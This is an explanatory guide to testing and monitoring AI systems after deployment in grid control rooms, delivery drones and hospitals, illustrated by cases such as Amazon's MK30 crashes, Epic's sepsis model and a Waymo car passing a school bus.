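# Testing AI Systems in Use: Evaluation Capacity and Intervention in Power Grids, Unmanned Aircraft and Other Safety-Critical Sectors

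## Why AI systems must be tested after they enter service

Post-deployment testing measures how well an AI system works for as long as people rely on it. Tests before launch are now common, but they cover one version of the software under the conditions the designers thought to include, often without the people who will later work with it. The software, the conditions and the people can all change after launch. An unnoticed decline in performance can leave a district without power if the system is in an electricity control room, or cause a crash if it is aboard an unmanned aircraft.

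A deployed system is an AI model together with the software, data feeds, equipment and people it works with, once the whole is at least partly in real use. The vendor is the company that supplies the AI system, and the operator is the organisation that uses it, such as a utility or a drone company.

### Where AI enters grid control and drone flight

A grid control room must keep the power that generators supply equal to the power that customers draw at every moment, because the wires store almost none. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does this for more than 27 million customers with about 1,250 generating units. In its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), forecasting is the most advanced use of AI. ERCOT runs models that predict, from two hours to a week ahead, how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power its large flexible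 customers will take. For handling alarms, NLR, a US national laboratory, has built a tool called SEA-IT around an AI model that runs on local computers. ERCOT also hopes that language models will recommend actions to control-room staff in an emergency, including load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. Automatic control, in which software acts without a person's approval, appears in the review only as a possibility, for example to regulate the grid's frequency. Staff would then have no chance to catch an error before it took effect, as they can with a wrong forecast.

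Drone software already acts without human input. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, for example, carries up to 5 pounds at up to 73 mph within about 7.5 miles of its base, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. For much of a flight, the remote pilot therefore cannot watch it directly, which the industry calls flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Software switches the drone between vertical and forward flight, detects obstacles, and determines when it has touched down and the propellers can stop. If bad weather, an obstacle or several failures at once make it unsafe to continue, the software scans the surroundings, selects a clear spot and lands there. An MK30 landed this way in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, after it clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery, and nobody was hurt.

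### Testing a model, testing a system, monitoring

Testing a model means feeding it recorded inputs and scoring its outputs against ground truth, the correct answers or actual outcomes. For example, a demand forecasting model might be given last year's weather and its forecasts compared with last year's metered demand. A system test runs the model together with its data feeds, screens and staff. It can show what happens to the forecast when the weather feed freezes, or whether a warning reaches the right desk in time, which a model score can't. Both kinds of test are evaluations, meaning planned measurements of how well a system meets a stated requirement. Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of the deployed system.

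The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report uses "monitoring" more broadly, to mean any measurement, continuous or not, made once a system enters "at least partial working operation". By that definition, a drone service that flies in only two towns is already deployed, and so is a forecast that only one shift uses. The researchers derived six categories of monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers.

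| Category | What it measures | Illustration from a control room or drone service |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Error of each day's demand forecast against metered demand |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | Delay between a sensor reading and its arrival at the model |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and how clear and good its outputs are for them | Share of recommendations that control-room staff override |
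| Security | Where attack or misuse could succeed | Resistance to false position signals sent to a drone |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and directives | Flights above the permitted altitude |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Noise for residents under a delivery route |

The categories make a useful checklist, though Rao and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap. The researchers wrote mainly with generative AI in mind and collected what practitioners find difficult, so a utility could not certify itself against their list. Workshop participants complained about this lack of standards, poor visibility into vendors' models, and the money and staff that monitoring requires.

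### Four reasons why earlier results stop holding

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can lower its performance. When only the inputs change (data drift), as in a heatwave hotter than any in the training records, an operator can detect the change by comparing new inputs with old ones. When the relation changes (concept drift), the inputs may look normal while the outputs become wrong. For example, electricity demand may differ from past demand on the same weekday at the same temperature. Detecting concept drift requires comparing the system's outputs with ground truth, such as measured demand.

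*Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) attributes sudden shifts in Alberta's electricity demand to pandemic lockdowns and wildfires, and a modest decline to rooftop solar panels, which more than offset the growth in demand from a rising population. Training one model on data from many areas helped some forecasting methods through such periods and hurt others, so there seems to be no single remedy. For solar generation, *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) recommends drift detection and scheduled retraining in every deployment. It also warns that the weather over a solar plant's 25-year life may fall outside the training data, which is a particular problem for models built from decision trees because they cannot extrapolate. Most of the models that ERCOT averages for its battery forecasts are of this type, though ERCOT adds a neural network for some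 extreme weather.

Physical conditions can also degrade a drone's performance once it is in service. After Amazon began flying in the Arizona desert, it found that dust could interfere with the altitude sensors on its MK30 drones, and it paused commercial service from January to April 2025.

Retraining corrects drift, but the retrained model is new and has no track record. The same is true of any updated software. On 16 December 2024 Amazon was testing an upgrade at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, when an MK30 drone cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later a second one did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, explains that the software shut the propellers down because faulty readings from the lidar (laser ranging) sensors registered as a landing. The National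 Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the record reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING, although early accounts, including DroneDJ's (2025), had also blamed rain.

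The MK30 had won regulatory approval and started commercial flights only the month before, but the approval tests did not cover the new software version. The aircraft's design did not make up for this gap. Amazon says the flight-critical systems are redundant, so that no single point of failure can cause loss of control, but this kind of redundancy protects against one part breaking and does much less against a software change that affects every aircraft in the same way. The false altitude stopped the propellers, and it would hardly matter whether a learned model or ordinary code produced it, which is a good argument for testing whole systems. To Amazon's credit, it was flying the aircraft at a test range, and the crashes injured nobody.

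Generative AI is harder to test than most demand forecasting models because a language model may respond differently to the same inputs, whereas a trained decision tree always returns the same number. Rao and colleagues note that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can produce different results when a user gives it the same task twice. In an invented example, a control-room assistant receives the same forty alarms twice after a storm, and lists the failed transformer first on one run and ninth on the other. If the assistant makes that mistake on one run in twenty, a single trial has a 95% chance of missing it. ERCOT gives the probabilistic nature of language models as one reason their reliability in critical applications is limited.

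People also change, partly because of the system. One participant in the NIST workshops used the term "interpretive drift" for the way users alter their behaviour as they use a tool. Control-room staff, for example, might check each AI forecast against their own estimate for the first few months, then stop because the forecast is nearly always right. Errors they used to catch would then go through, making the deployed system as a whole worse than it was at launch. A test of the model alone would not detect this because the model's error rate would not have changed.

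### A hospital model that fell short of its vendor's figures

Medicine has an unusually well-documented case, because hospitals and universities publish independent checks on the models that vendors sell them. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Such models are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

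In 2021 Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and others at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 admissions and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged a third of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12% of flagged patients had it. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* adds that alerts went out for nearly one in five admitted patients. Part of the gap between the Michigan result and Epic's own figures came from Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning, as Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection.

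One hospital's result could be bad luck, so Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled the outside studies of Epic's tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The sepsis model scored 0.65 across three studies and 922,754 patients, with a confidence interval (0.61 to 0.70) wholly below Epic's. In one network of nine hospitals, its score ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Another Epic tool, an index that predicts when a patient will deteriorate, scored 0.79, almost matching the 0.80 in Epic's own tests.

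Epic had meanwhile replaced the model with version 2, which came out in November 2022, learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 in 227,091 hospital encounters across four health systems, while version 1 kept running in the background and nobody acted on its scores. Engineers call this shadow running, and it is one of the easiest ways to compare two models fairly. Version 2 scored 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and beat version 1 at every site.

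The model still needed local adjustment. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, on a scale of 0 to 100. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. A case counted as sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, so this effect was probably small here.

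In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that the 2026 review mostly covered first-generation models. That objection is fair up to a point, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, four years after the Michigan result.

The first model probably never performed as well in those hospitals as in the vendor's tests, which means that little of this is drift in the strict sense. An operator that had tested the model on its own patients could have found the gap within months.

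### The working cycle

Testing in service runs in a cycle. The operator first lists the AI systems it uses, including AI features added by updates to older products. For each system, it writes down what the system must do and its operating envelope, the conditions under which tests have shown it to work and staff may use it. The operator then records the system's inputs and outputs and what staff do with the outputs, and tests the system against those requirements. Someone has to judge whether the results are strong enough to support a decision, since three bad forecasts in a week may be due to drift or to a single unusual cold front.

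The operator then acts, but one workshop participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". An intervention protocol sets out that plan in written rules on which results trigger which actions, who decides, how fast, and how normal use resumes. A trigger is a measured value or event, fixed in advance, that requires a stated action. The action may be to narrow the system's use, withdraw the system, or switch to a fallback (a simpler system or manual procedure). The operator also reports the failure to the vendor, the regulator and, where possible, others who run the same system. For example, Amazon reported the Waco cable strike itself, and the Federal Aviation Administration opened an inquiry.

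Last, the operator tests the corrected system again before returning it to full use. A repair is usually another software update, and a software update caused the Pendleton crashes.

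## Listing the systems in use and stating what each must do

The working cycle starts with an inventory that lists each use of AI separately, even when several uses share one product. A utility might use the same language model to draft emails to customers and to summarise alarms in the control room. A wrong alarm summary can do far more harm than a clumsy email, so each use needs its own tests.

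The table shows two invented entries, one for a tool that forecasts electricity demand and one for the obstacle detection on a drone that a utility flies along its power lines.

| Entry | Demand forecast | Obstacle detection |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict tomorrow's demand, hour by hour, so that staff can schedule enough generation | Stop the drone before it hits a wire, tree or structure |
| Version | Model 4.2, retrained 1 October | Flight software 7.1 |
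| Vendor | Forecasting company | Drone manufacturer |
| Data sources | Meters, calendar, a commercial weather forecast | Two forward cameras |
| Authority | Advises | Acts alone |
| Responsible person | Head of day-ahead scheduling | Chief remote pilot |
| Fallback | The previous forecasting method | Flights only within the remote pilot's sight |

The authority entry is the easiest to get wrong. A system may advise, act once a person approves, or act alone, and its official authority can differ from its authority in practice. If staff have ten seconds to approve each switching action during a storm, they will approve nearly all of them, and the system effectively acts alone. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) ask utilities to write down which decisions the AI makes, which stay with people, and when the AI should stop and alert someone. They wrote the workbook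 at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, with the consultancy ScottMadden. They also count it as a red flag if nobody is accountable for monitoring the AI's performance, which is a good reason to enter a person rather than a department.

### How systems get missed

Purchasing records can miss AI that arrives in an update to software the operator already owns. Suppose a utility bought an outage-management program in 2019, and a routine update in 2026 replaces the formula that estimates repair times with a learned model. The screen looks the same and the contract hasn't changed, so nothing prompts the operator to test the new model. To catch such changes, the operator can read release notes and require vendors, by contract, to give notice before they switch on an AI feature.

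Some systems depend on another company's AI. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, plans to base its demand forecasts on WeatherNext 2, an AI weather model from Google, according to Utility Dive (2026). An inventory that listed only the demand model would miss the weather model. If Google updated WeatherNext 2, the inputs to the demand forecast would change even though the utility had changed nothing.

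Staff also find their own uses for AI. Santee Cooper is rolling out several hundred licences for Google's Gemini Enterprise, and staff could put that single purchase to hundreds of uses. Jones and colleagues describe another large utility, unnamed, where a team planned to build an outage-planning tool on ChatGPT until a readiness review found that the company's agreements did not allow it. An operator therefore has to ask its staff what they use, preferably without threatening punishment.

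### New York's order

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, opened an inquiry into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The commission ordered utilities to file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses and to disclose their AI policies, procedures and protocols. It will then judge those procedures "for adequacy and robustness against commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", according to Utility Dive.

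New York utilities must report their AI use twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission gave them 60 days, until mid-November, to make the first filings.

The regulators already knew of some uses. National Grid, for example, uses a system called GridCARE to free up grid capacity for large new customers, and the New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone images for vegetation management. But the regulators wrote that "the actual extent and scope" of AI in the state's utility operations "remains unclear". They worried about invented outputs, bias, opaque models, privacy, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and warned that these could affect the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure.

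The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition depends on what the software does, so a utility can't leave a tool out because the vendor calls it "analytics". Taken literally, though, it is broad enough to cover protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty lines, even though many of them simply compare a current with a fixed number. A utility will probably need a narrower working rule, such as including anything whose behaviour comes from training on data, and should write that rule at the top of the inventory.

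News accounts of the order mention no requirement to submit test results. A utility could perhaps comply by submitting a list of systems and its policies, without testing whether any of the systems works. A twice-yearly list can also be months out of date, so the operator should correct each entry whenever the system changes.

### Ranking by consequence

A utility with sixty systems on its list can't test them all with equal care. It can rank them by what would happen if a system's output were wrong and nobody noticed. Assuming that nobody notices matters because many systems seem safe only as long as somebody checks their output.

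Jones and colleagues start with a list of common uses, which they sort into four levels of consequence. Monitoring equipment health is Low, because engineers review the results and ordinary inspections continue anyway. Demand forecasting is Moderate. Wildfire detection and work by robots and inspection drones are High, because errors can injure or kill people. The Highest level includes software that changes the grid's protection settings by itself, too fast for anyone to step in.

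Forecasting is rated Moderate partly because staff have hours or a day to review and adjust the forecast. That reason no longer applies if they have stopped checking it. Santee Cooper's chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, told journalists that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts (MW). Utility Dive reports that running short on a freezing or scorching day could cost the utility up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power.

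The catalogue is less helpful where it groups systems with different degrees of authority. One entry at the Highest level covers both language models that recommend actions to control-room staff in complex events, which ERCOT hopes to have, and microgrids that run without any human oversight. An operator should rate the two separately.

The utility then scores its own system from 0 (no impact) to 5 (serious impact) in nine categories and adds up the scores. A total of 0 to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 medium and 31 to 45 high. The scores below are examples for a case where an error goes unnoticed until it does damage.

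| Category | Demand forecast | Obstacle detection |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | 3 | 1 |
| Length of outage | 2 | 1 |
| Safety | 2 | 5 |
| Damage to equipment | 1 | 3 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of critical data | 0 | 0 |
| Economic cost | 4 | 2 |
| Reliability statistics | 2 | 1 |
| Reputation | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **17 (medium)** | **15 (low)** |

On these scores, a drone that could kill someone ranks below a forecast whose errors would mostly cost money, which reverses the order in the catalogue. This happens because the scores are added together. A system could score 5 for loss of service, length of outage and safety, 0 for everything else, and still come out as low risk. It would then not need the deeper risk analysis, which Jones and colleagues require only for medium and high totals. Their score sheet does have a space for the catalogue rating above the scores, so a careful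 team would notice the mismatch. A simple fix is to let the highest single score set a minimum risk level, so that any 5 for safety makes the system high risk whatever the total.

The deeper analysis covers three ways the system can fail: it is unavailable, its output is wrong, or its output comes too late. For each, the utility writes down how the failure could happen, what its effects would be and how staff would detect it. For most systems, testing should focus on wrong output, because staff usually notice a blank screen at once but can't tell a wrong number from a right one by looking at it.

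### From a purpose to a requirement

A testable requirement has a measure, a limit, the conditions under which the limit applies, and the period over which the operator judges performance. "Forecast demand accurately" has none of these, so no test could show that a tool had failed to meet it. Jones and colleagues also ask for a baseline, meaning the performance of whatever the AI replaces. An average error of 3% is an improvement only if the old method's average error was higher.

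All the figures in the two examples that follow are illustrative, apart from those for Santee Cooper and Amazon.

The average hourly error, as a percentage of metered demand, is not enough to judge the demand forecast, because a few hours of large error barely change it. Suppose the forecast is off by 2% in 714 hours of a 720-hour month, and 12% too low in the six hours of one freezing morning. If demand that morning was 5,000 MW, the utility was 600 MW short, but the average error for the month is still only 2.1%.

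The requirement therefore needs a second measure, which counts the hours when the forecast was much too low. The utility can work out the limit from its own costs. Say it keeps 250 MW of spare generation ready. If its demand is as sensitive to temperature as Santee Cooper's, a weather forecast that is 2.5 degrees off would use all of that up. If each hour short then costs $100,000, and managers will accept a loss of $500,000 a winter, the limit is five hours. The full requirement might read:

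> The forecast issued by 10 a.m. for the next day shall have an average error of at most 3% over each calendar month. It shall not fall more than 250 MW below metered demand in more than five hours each winter. Both limits apply when the forecast temperature is between 15°F and 102°F and the weather data are less than three hours old.

The conditions refer to tomorrow's forecast temperature because staff need conditions they can check when the tool runs, and nobody knows the actual temperature at that point.

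For the drone, the limit comes from the distance it needs to stop. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before braking starts and a deceleration *a*, that distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. A drone flying at 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, needs 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres. With some margin, the function must detect obstacles from 25 metres. Wires are probably the hardest common case, and it was a cable that Amazon's drone clipped in Waco. The requirement might be:

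> The function shall detect a wire at least 10 millimetres thick from at least 25 metres away in at least 99% of 500 staged approaches, before release and every three months afterwards. In normal flights, it shall stop the drone without cause no more than once per 100 kilometres, assessed monthly. Both limits apply in daylight, without rain or blowing dust, at up to 10 metres per second.

The approaches must be staged because, in ordinary flying, a wire the function misses may leave no trace unless the drone hits it. False stops are limited because a remote pilot who deals with them all day will want to switch the function off. The figure of 500 is a placeholder until someone works out how many approaches are needed to support a claim of 99%.

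The speed limit and the detection distance depend on each other. At 15 metres per second the same drone needs about 36 metres to stop, so it could pass every detection test at 25 metres and still hit the wire. At 73 mph, the top speed of Amazon's MK30, the same formula gives about 150 metres, so an operator can't copy a limit from one aircraft to another.

The conditions in each requirement form the operating envelope. Tests have to cover combinations of these conditions, since separate tests at dusk and in drizzle don't show how the function performs in drizzle at dusk. The envelope should also include what people do. If the forecast passed its trial while an experienced scheduler checked it every morning, that check is one of the conditions.

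An operator may also be tempted to narrow the envelope until the system always passes. If staff may not use a forecasting tool below 15°F, it will never fail on the coldest mornings, but the utility will also go without its forecast when it most needs a good one. The operator should count the hours each system spends outside its envelope and, if there are many, ask whether the system is still worth having.

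### Changes that require a new test

A system needs a new test if a change alters anything the old result depended on. Jones and colleagues ask utilities how often they will retrain a model and what testing will validate the new version, but leave the answers to the utilities.

A retrained model may do better than the old one on average but worse on cold mornings. The operator should test both on the same recorded days, including the worst on record, and then run the new model alongside the old one for a while without acting on its output. Some forecasting tools retrain every night, so their tests have to be automatic, and yesterday's version has to stay in service whenever the new one fails.

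A new sensor can invalidate an earlier test result even if it looks like an upgrade. Suppose the drone's camera is 4,000 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view. At 25 metres, a 10-millimetre wire is about 1.4 pixels thick. A replacement with the same number of pixels and a 90-degree field of view would show more of the surroundings, but the wire would shrink to 0.8 of a pixel, so the operator would have to repeat all the staged approaches.

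Conditions change when a system moves to a new region, as Amazon found with the dust in Arizona, and the operator needs to test the system on whatever differs there. A demand model trained on data from a city with gas heating will probably do badly in a town that heats with electricity. The utility can easily check this on the town's past records before anyone relies on the forecasts.

A system also needs a new test when it is given more authority, even if its software hasn't changed. If the utility lets the forecasting tool start generators without approval, the utility has to rank the tool again, and a 3% average error that was acceptable when the tool only gave advice may now be too high.

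The operator can't apply any of these rules without knowing that a change happened. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* recommends logging every retraining and update as strictly as a change to a protection relay's settings. Without such a log, staff who find a bad forecast can't tell which version of the system produced it.

The main objection to full testing after every update is that vendors update software often, so operators will be tempted to delay updates, including security fixes. A reasonable compromise is a short, fixed test after every change and the full test when the model, sensors, region or authority changes. The operator should also ask what the changed code can affect, rather than rely on the vendor's word that an update is minor, and run the full test if the code can affect anything that could stop a propeller, as at Pendleton. The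 operator can install an urgent security fix immediately, with the system on its fallback until the short test is done.

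## Recording what the system does and building a place to test it

To check a system against its requirements, the operator needs a record of the inputs, the outputs, the model version, the model's settings, what staff did with the output, and what eventually happened. Most control rooms and drone companies already store some of this, usually on several computers run by different teams. Figures in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

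### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026 an empty driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a question asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash.

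| Part of the record | What it covers in this case | What an investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Images of the bus, its lights and its stop arms | Whether the car and the agent had a clear view of the signals |
| Outputs | The question, then the decision to drive on | Whether the car was unsure about the bus or ignored it |
| Model version | The driving software and its latest update | Whether the car already had the newest fix |
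| Settings | Rules on when the car asks for help and how it uses the answer | Whether one wrong answer was enough to send it past the bus |
| Staff response | "No" | Whether a person made a mistake |
| Outcome | The car passed the bus | That anything had gone wrong |

The version matters because a month earlier, while federal regulators were investigating similar incidents, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. If this car lacked the update, Waymo needed to install it, but if the car already had it, the update didn't prevent this kind of failure.

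Without a record of the agent's reply, engineers would probably have looked for a fault in how the car recognises buses, even though the car had stopped and asked the right question. The better remedy might be to give the agent a clearer picture, or to require a second person to confirm a "No" near a school bus.

The outcome is the easiest part of the record to lose. Austin's school district reported the incidents, and its bus had cameras that photograph vehicles passing the stop arms. A company that saved detailed records only after crashes would have kept no detailed records from that morning.

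### Keeping the record usable

The operator should store each input exactly as the model received it, with its time of arrival. Utilities correct meter readings and weather services revise their data, sometimes weeks later. If the operator tests a new forecasting model on the corrected data, the model will look better than it would have been with the data available at the time.

Each output needs a reference number that stays with it from the model to the screen and on to whatever staff do in response. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops found it hard to log systems spread over many computers, and a shared number is a simple way to link the log entries.

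A version name such as "4.2" doesn't reliably identify a model file, because someone can change the file without changing its name. A hash, which is a short code calculated from the whole file, changes if even one character of the file does. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for UK public bodies, includes "hashed and archived" models in a deployment checklist. With the archived file, the operator can rerun the old version on the inputs from the day in question.

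Rerunning a language model may not reproduce its original answer, so the operator has to save the answer that staff saw, along with the full prompt, the settings and any documents the model looked up. The AI system also needs its own identity in the logs, as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, recommends. If an AI agent opens a circuit breaker through a dispatcher's account, the log will show that the dispatcher opened it.

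Boban suggests tracking how often staff override the system and how often they later reverse its decisions. An override rate near zero is hard to interpret, since the forecasts may be excellent or nobody may be reading them. Response times help to distinguish the two, because a scheduler who accepts a 24-hour forecast two seconds after it appears hasn't compared it with anything.

Records from different computers also need a common time, so that investigators can put events in order. After the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 and affected about 60 million people, more than 75 experts worked through over 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. They still struggled to order the events because "not all data is time-synchronised with sufficient accuracy" (final report, quoted in WattClarity's *Final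 Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'*, 2026). They also could not establish why some generating units had disconnected before the blackout, because the owners had no fault recordings. The blackout was a voltage problem rather than an AI failure, but someone investigating an AI failure would need the same kind of evidence.

If each clock may be wrong by up to *e*, two clocks may disagree by up to 2*e*, so the order of two events is certain only when their recorded times are more than 2*e* apart. Suppose the clocks in a control room are accurate to one second, and they record an AI system recommending a switching action at 12:33:16 and a breaker opening at 12:33:17. The breaker may have opened first, in which case staff weren't following the recommendation. Many substations already have satellite-controlled clocks, which reduce *e* to about a millionth of a second, though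 a demand forecast doesn't need that much precision.

The recorder also has to survive the failure it records. In Spain, measuring equipment stopped working when the power went out, which delayed the grid operator's final data, according to S&P Global. A recorder should have its own battery and send copies of its log to a second site. The AI system and the staff whose decisions are logged should be able to add entries but not alter or delete them.

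Storing video can become expensive. Two drone cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second fill 4.5 gigabytes an hour. An operator might keep all footage for a month, and after that only the half-minute before and after each emergency stop or intervention by the remote pilot. It should also keep a random sample of uneventful flights, because a wire that the software failed to detect triggers no stop, and the footage of it would otherwise be deleted.

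### Finding out what the right answer was

Meter readings show within a day or so how accurate a demand forecast was. Many other systems are harder to score. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes the correct answers for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

CISA gives the example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. If it issues a warning on 1 March, nobody can call the warning false before 31 March. Until then the operator can treat the score as provisional and look at early evidence, such as vibration readings. If staff replace the suspect part, the generator won't fail and the warning will look false, so they should examine the old part for wear before they throw it away.

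Where an expert has to supply the correct answer, the operator can check a sample. Suppose a model examines 10,000 drone photographs of power lines and flags 200 of them, and line engineers confirm that 150 of those show real defects. Three quarters of the model's flags are right. The engineers then check 500 photographs at random from the 9,800 it did not flag, and find five defects. At that rate the model missed about 98 defects in total, so it found only about 60% of all the defects. An operator that checked only the flagged photographs would not learn how many defects the model missed. An estimate based on five defects is rough, so the operator has to work out how many photographs to check.

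Correct predictions are hardest to score when staff prevent them from coming true. Suppose a line can safely carry 500 megawatts (MW), and an AI system predicts that it will carry 550 MW at 5 p.m. Staff respond by moving 200 MW of generation from one power station to another, and the line peaks at 425 MW. If we simply compared the predicted and actual loads, we would count the prediction as a false alarm with an error of 125 MW. The system's score would therefore fall as staff got better at responding to warnings. With Epic's sepsis alerts, the risk was that the score would be too high.

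The operator can estimate what would have happened if staff had not acted. If its grid model shows that shifting generation reduces the flow on this line by 60% of the amount shifted, staff cut the flow by 120 MW. Without that cut, the flow would have reached about 545 MW, so the warning was right and the prediction was only 5 MW too high. This estimate depends on the 60% figure being accurate, which engineers can check on days when staff shifted generation for other reasons.

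Staff tend to act on the most serious warnings, so scoring only the cases in which nobody acted would leave mostly mild ones. The operator can hide a small random share of warnings from staff and see what happens when the predictions are low-stakes, but not when a line might overload.

Whatever method it chooses, the operator should mark every case in which staff acted. Otherwise, a model retrained on that afternoon's data may learn that the line was never in danger and give no warning next time. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how closer links between monitoring and intervention affect the detection of drift, and Rao and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. An operator whose staff begin to act on more warnings should expect more apparent false alarms, and shouldn't conclude from them alone that the model has got worse.

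### Five ways to test

An operator can learn a lot about a new version before letting it affect customers or aircraft. The five methods below differ mainly in how much of the real system they involve.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded cases | Errors on known past cases, including ones that an update introduced | How events would have changed in response to the system | Staff time to choose and maintain the cases |
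| Shadow running | Faults in live data feeds, and errors under current conditions | Staff reactions, and events that don't occur during the trial | A second set of computers, and weeks or months of waiting |
| Simulation or digital twin | Responses to rare or dangerous events | Anything the simulation leaves out or gets wrong | Specialist work to build it and keep it accurate |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Delays, faults and incompatibilities in real devices | Most staff behaviour, and effects across a large fleet or grid | A laboratory, devices and engineers |
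| Limited release | Problems in actual use, including how people behave | Rare events, and conditions outside the trial | Close supervision, and the harm from any failure |

Replay can run a year of forecasts in minutes, so it suits testing after every update. The operator must keep the test cases out of the training data, because a model trained on the worst freeze on record will do well when tested on it. Replay works less well for drones. If the new software turns left three seconds into a recorded flight, the video still shows what the cameras saw as the drone flew straight ahead. The rest of the recording can't test steering, but it can still test whether the software detects a wire in a given image.

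Shadow running, in which the new version runs on live data while the old one stays in charge, reveals faults that don't show up in cleaned archived data, such as a weather feed that arrives 40 minutes late on Sundays. The method is slow, because nobody can see how a forecasting model handles a freeze until winter. On a drone, the second version also needs its own computing power, which adds weight and drains the battery.

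A simulation calculates how the world responds to the system's actions, so it can show a chain of consequences. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular grid or aircraft that engineers update with measurements from the real one. Engineers can disconnect two major lines in a simulated heatwave a thousand times, a test no utility would run on a grid serving customers. But a simulator that models altitude sensors as perfect would not have shown that Arizona dust interferes with the sensors on Amazon's drones. Before relying on a simulation, the operator should check that it reproduces several real events from the record.

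A hardware-in-the-loop test replaces part of the simulation with real devices. For a grid controller, the simulator calculates the voltages and currents at each instant, and amplifiers turn them into electrical signals. The controller reacts as it would in a substation, and its commands go back into the simulation. The test can show, for example, that the controller takes 80 milliseconds to respond when the software model assumed 10. The simulation has to run at the same speed as the hardware, so an hour of operation takes an hour to test. CISA suggests using virtual controllers to speed up testing when physical effects don't matter. A utility that can't run hardware-in-the-loop tests itself may be able to run them at a national laboratory such as Sandia or Idaho. For a drone, engineers could connect the real flight computer and lidar to a simulated flight, with the propellers removed, and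 feed in false altitude readings. A ground test like that might have exposed the fault behind the Pendleton crashes.

Limited release puts the system into real use on one shift, one part of the grid or one delivery route. It is the only one of the five that fully shows how people behave when the output matters. Managers tend to choose an enthusiastic team and an easy route, which can distort the result, so the operator should include at least one ordinary team and one difficult location within the operating envelope. Limited release also needs a fallback that staff have practised. Drone companies can fly at a dedicated test site first.

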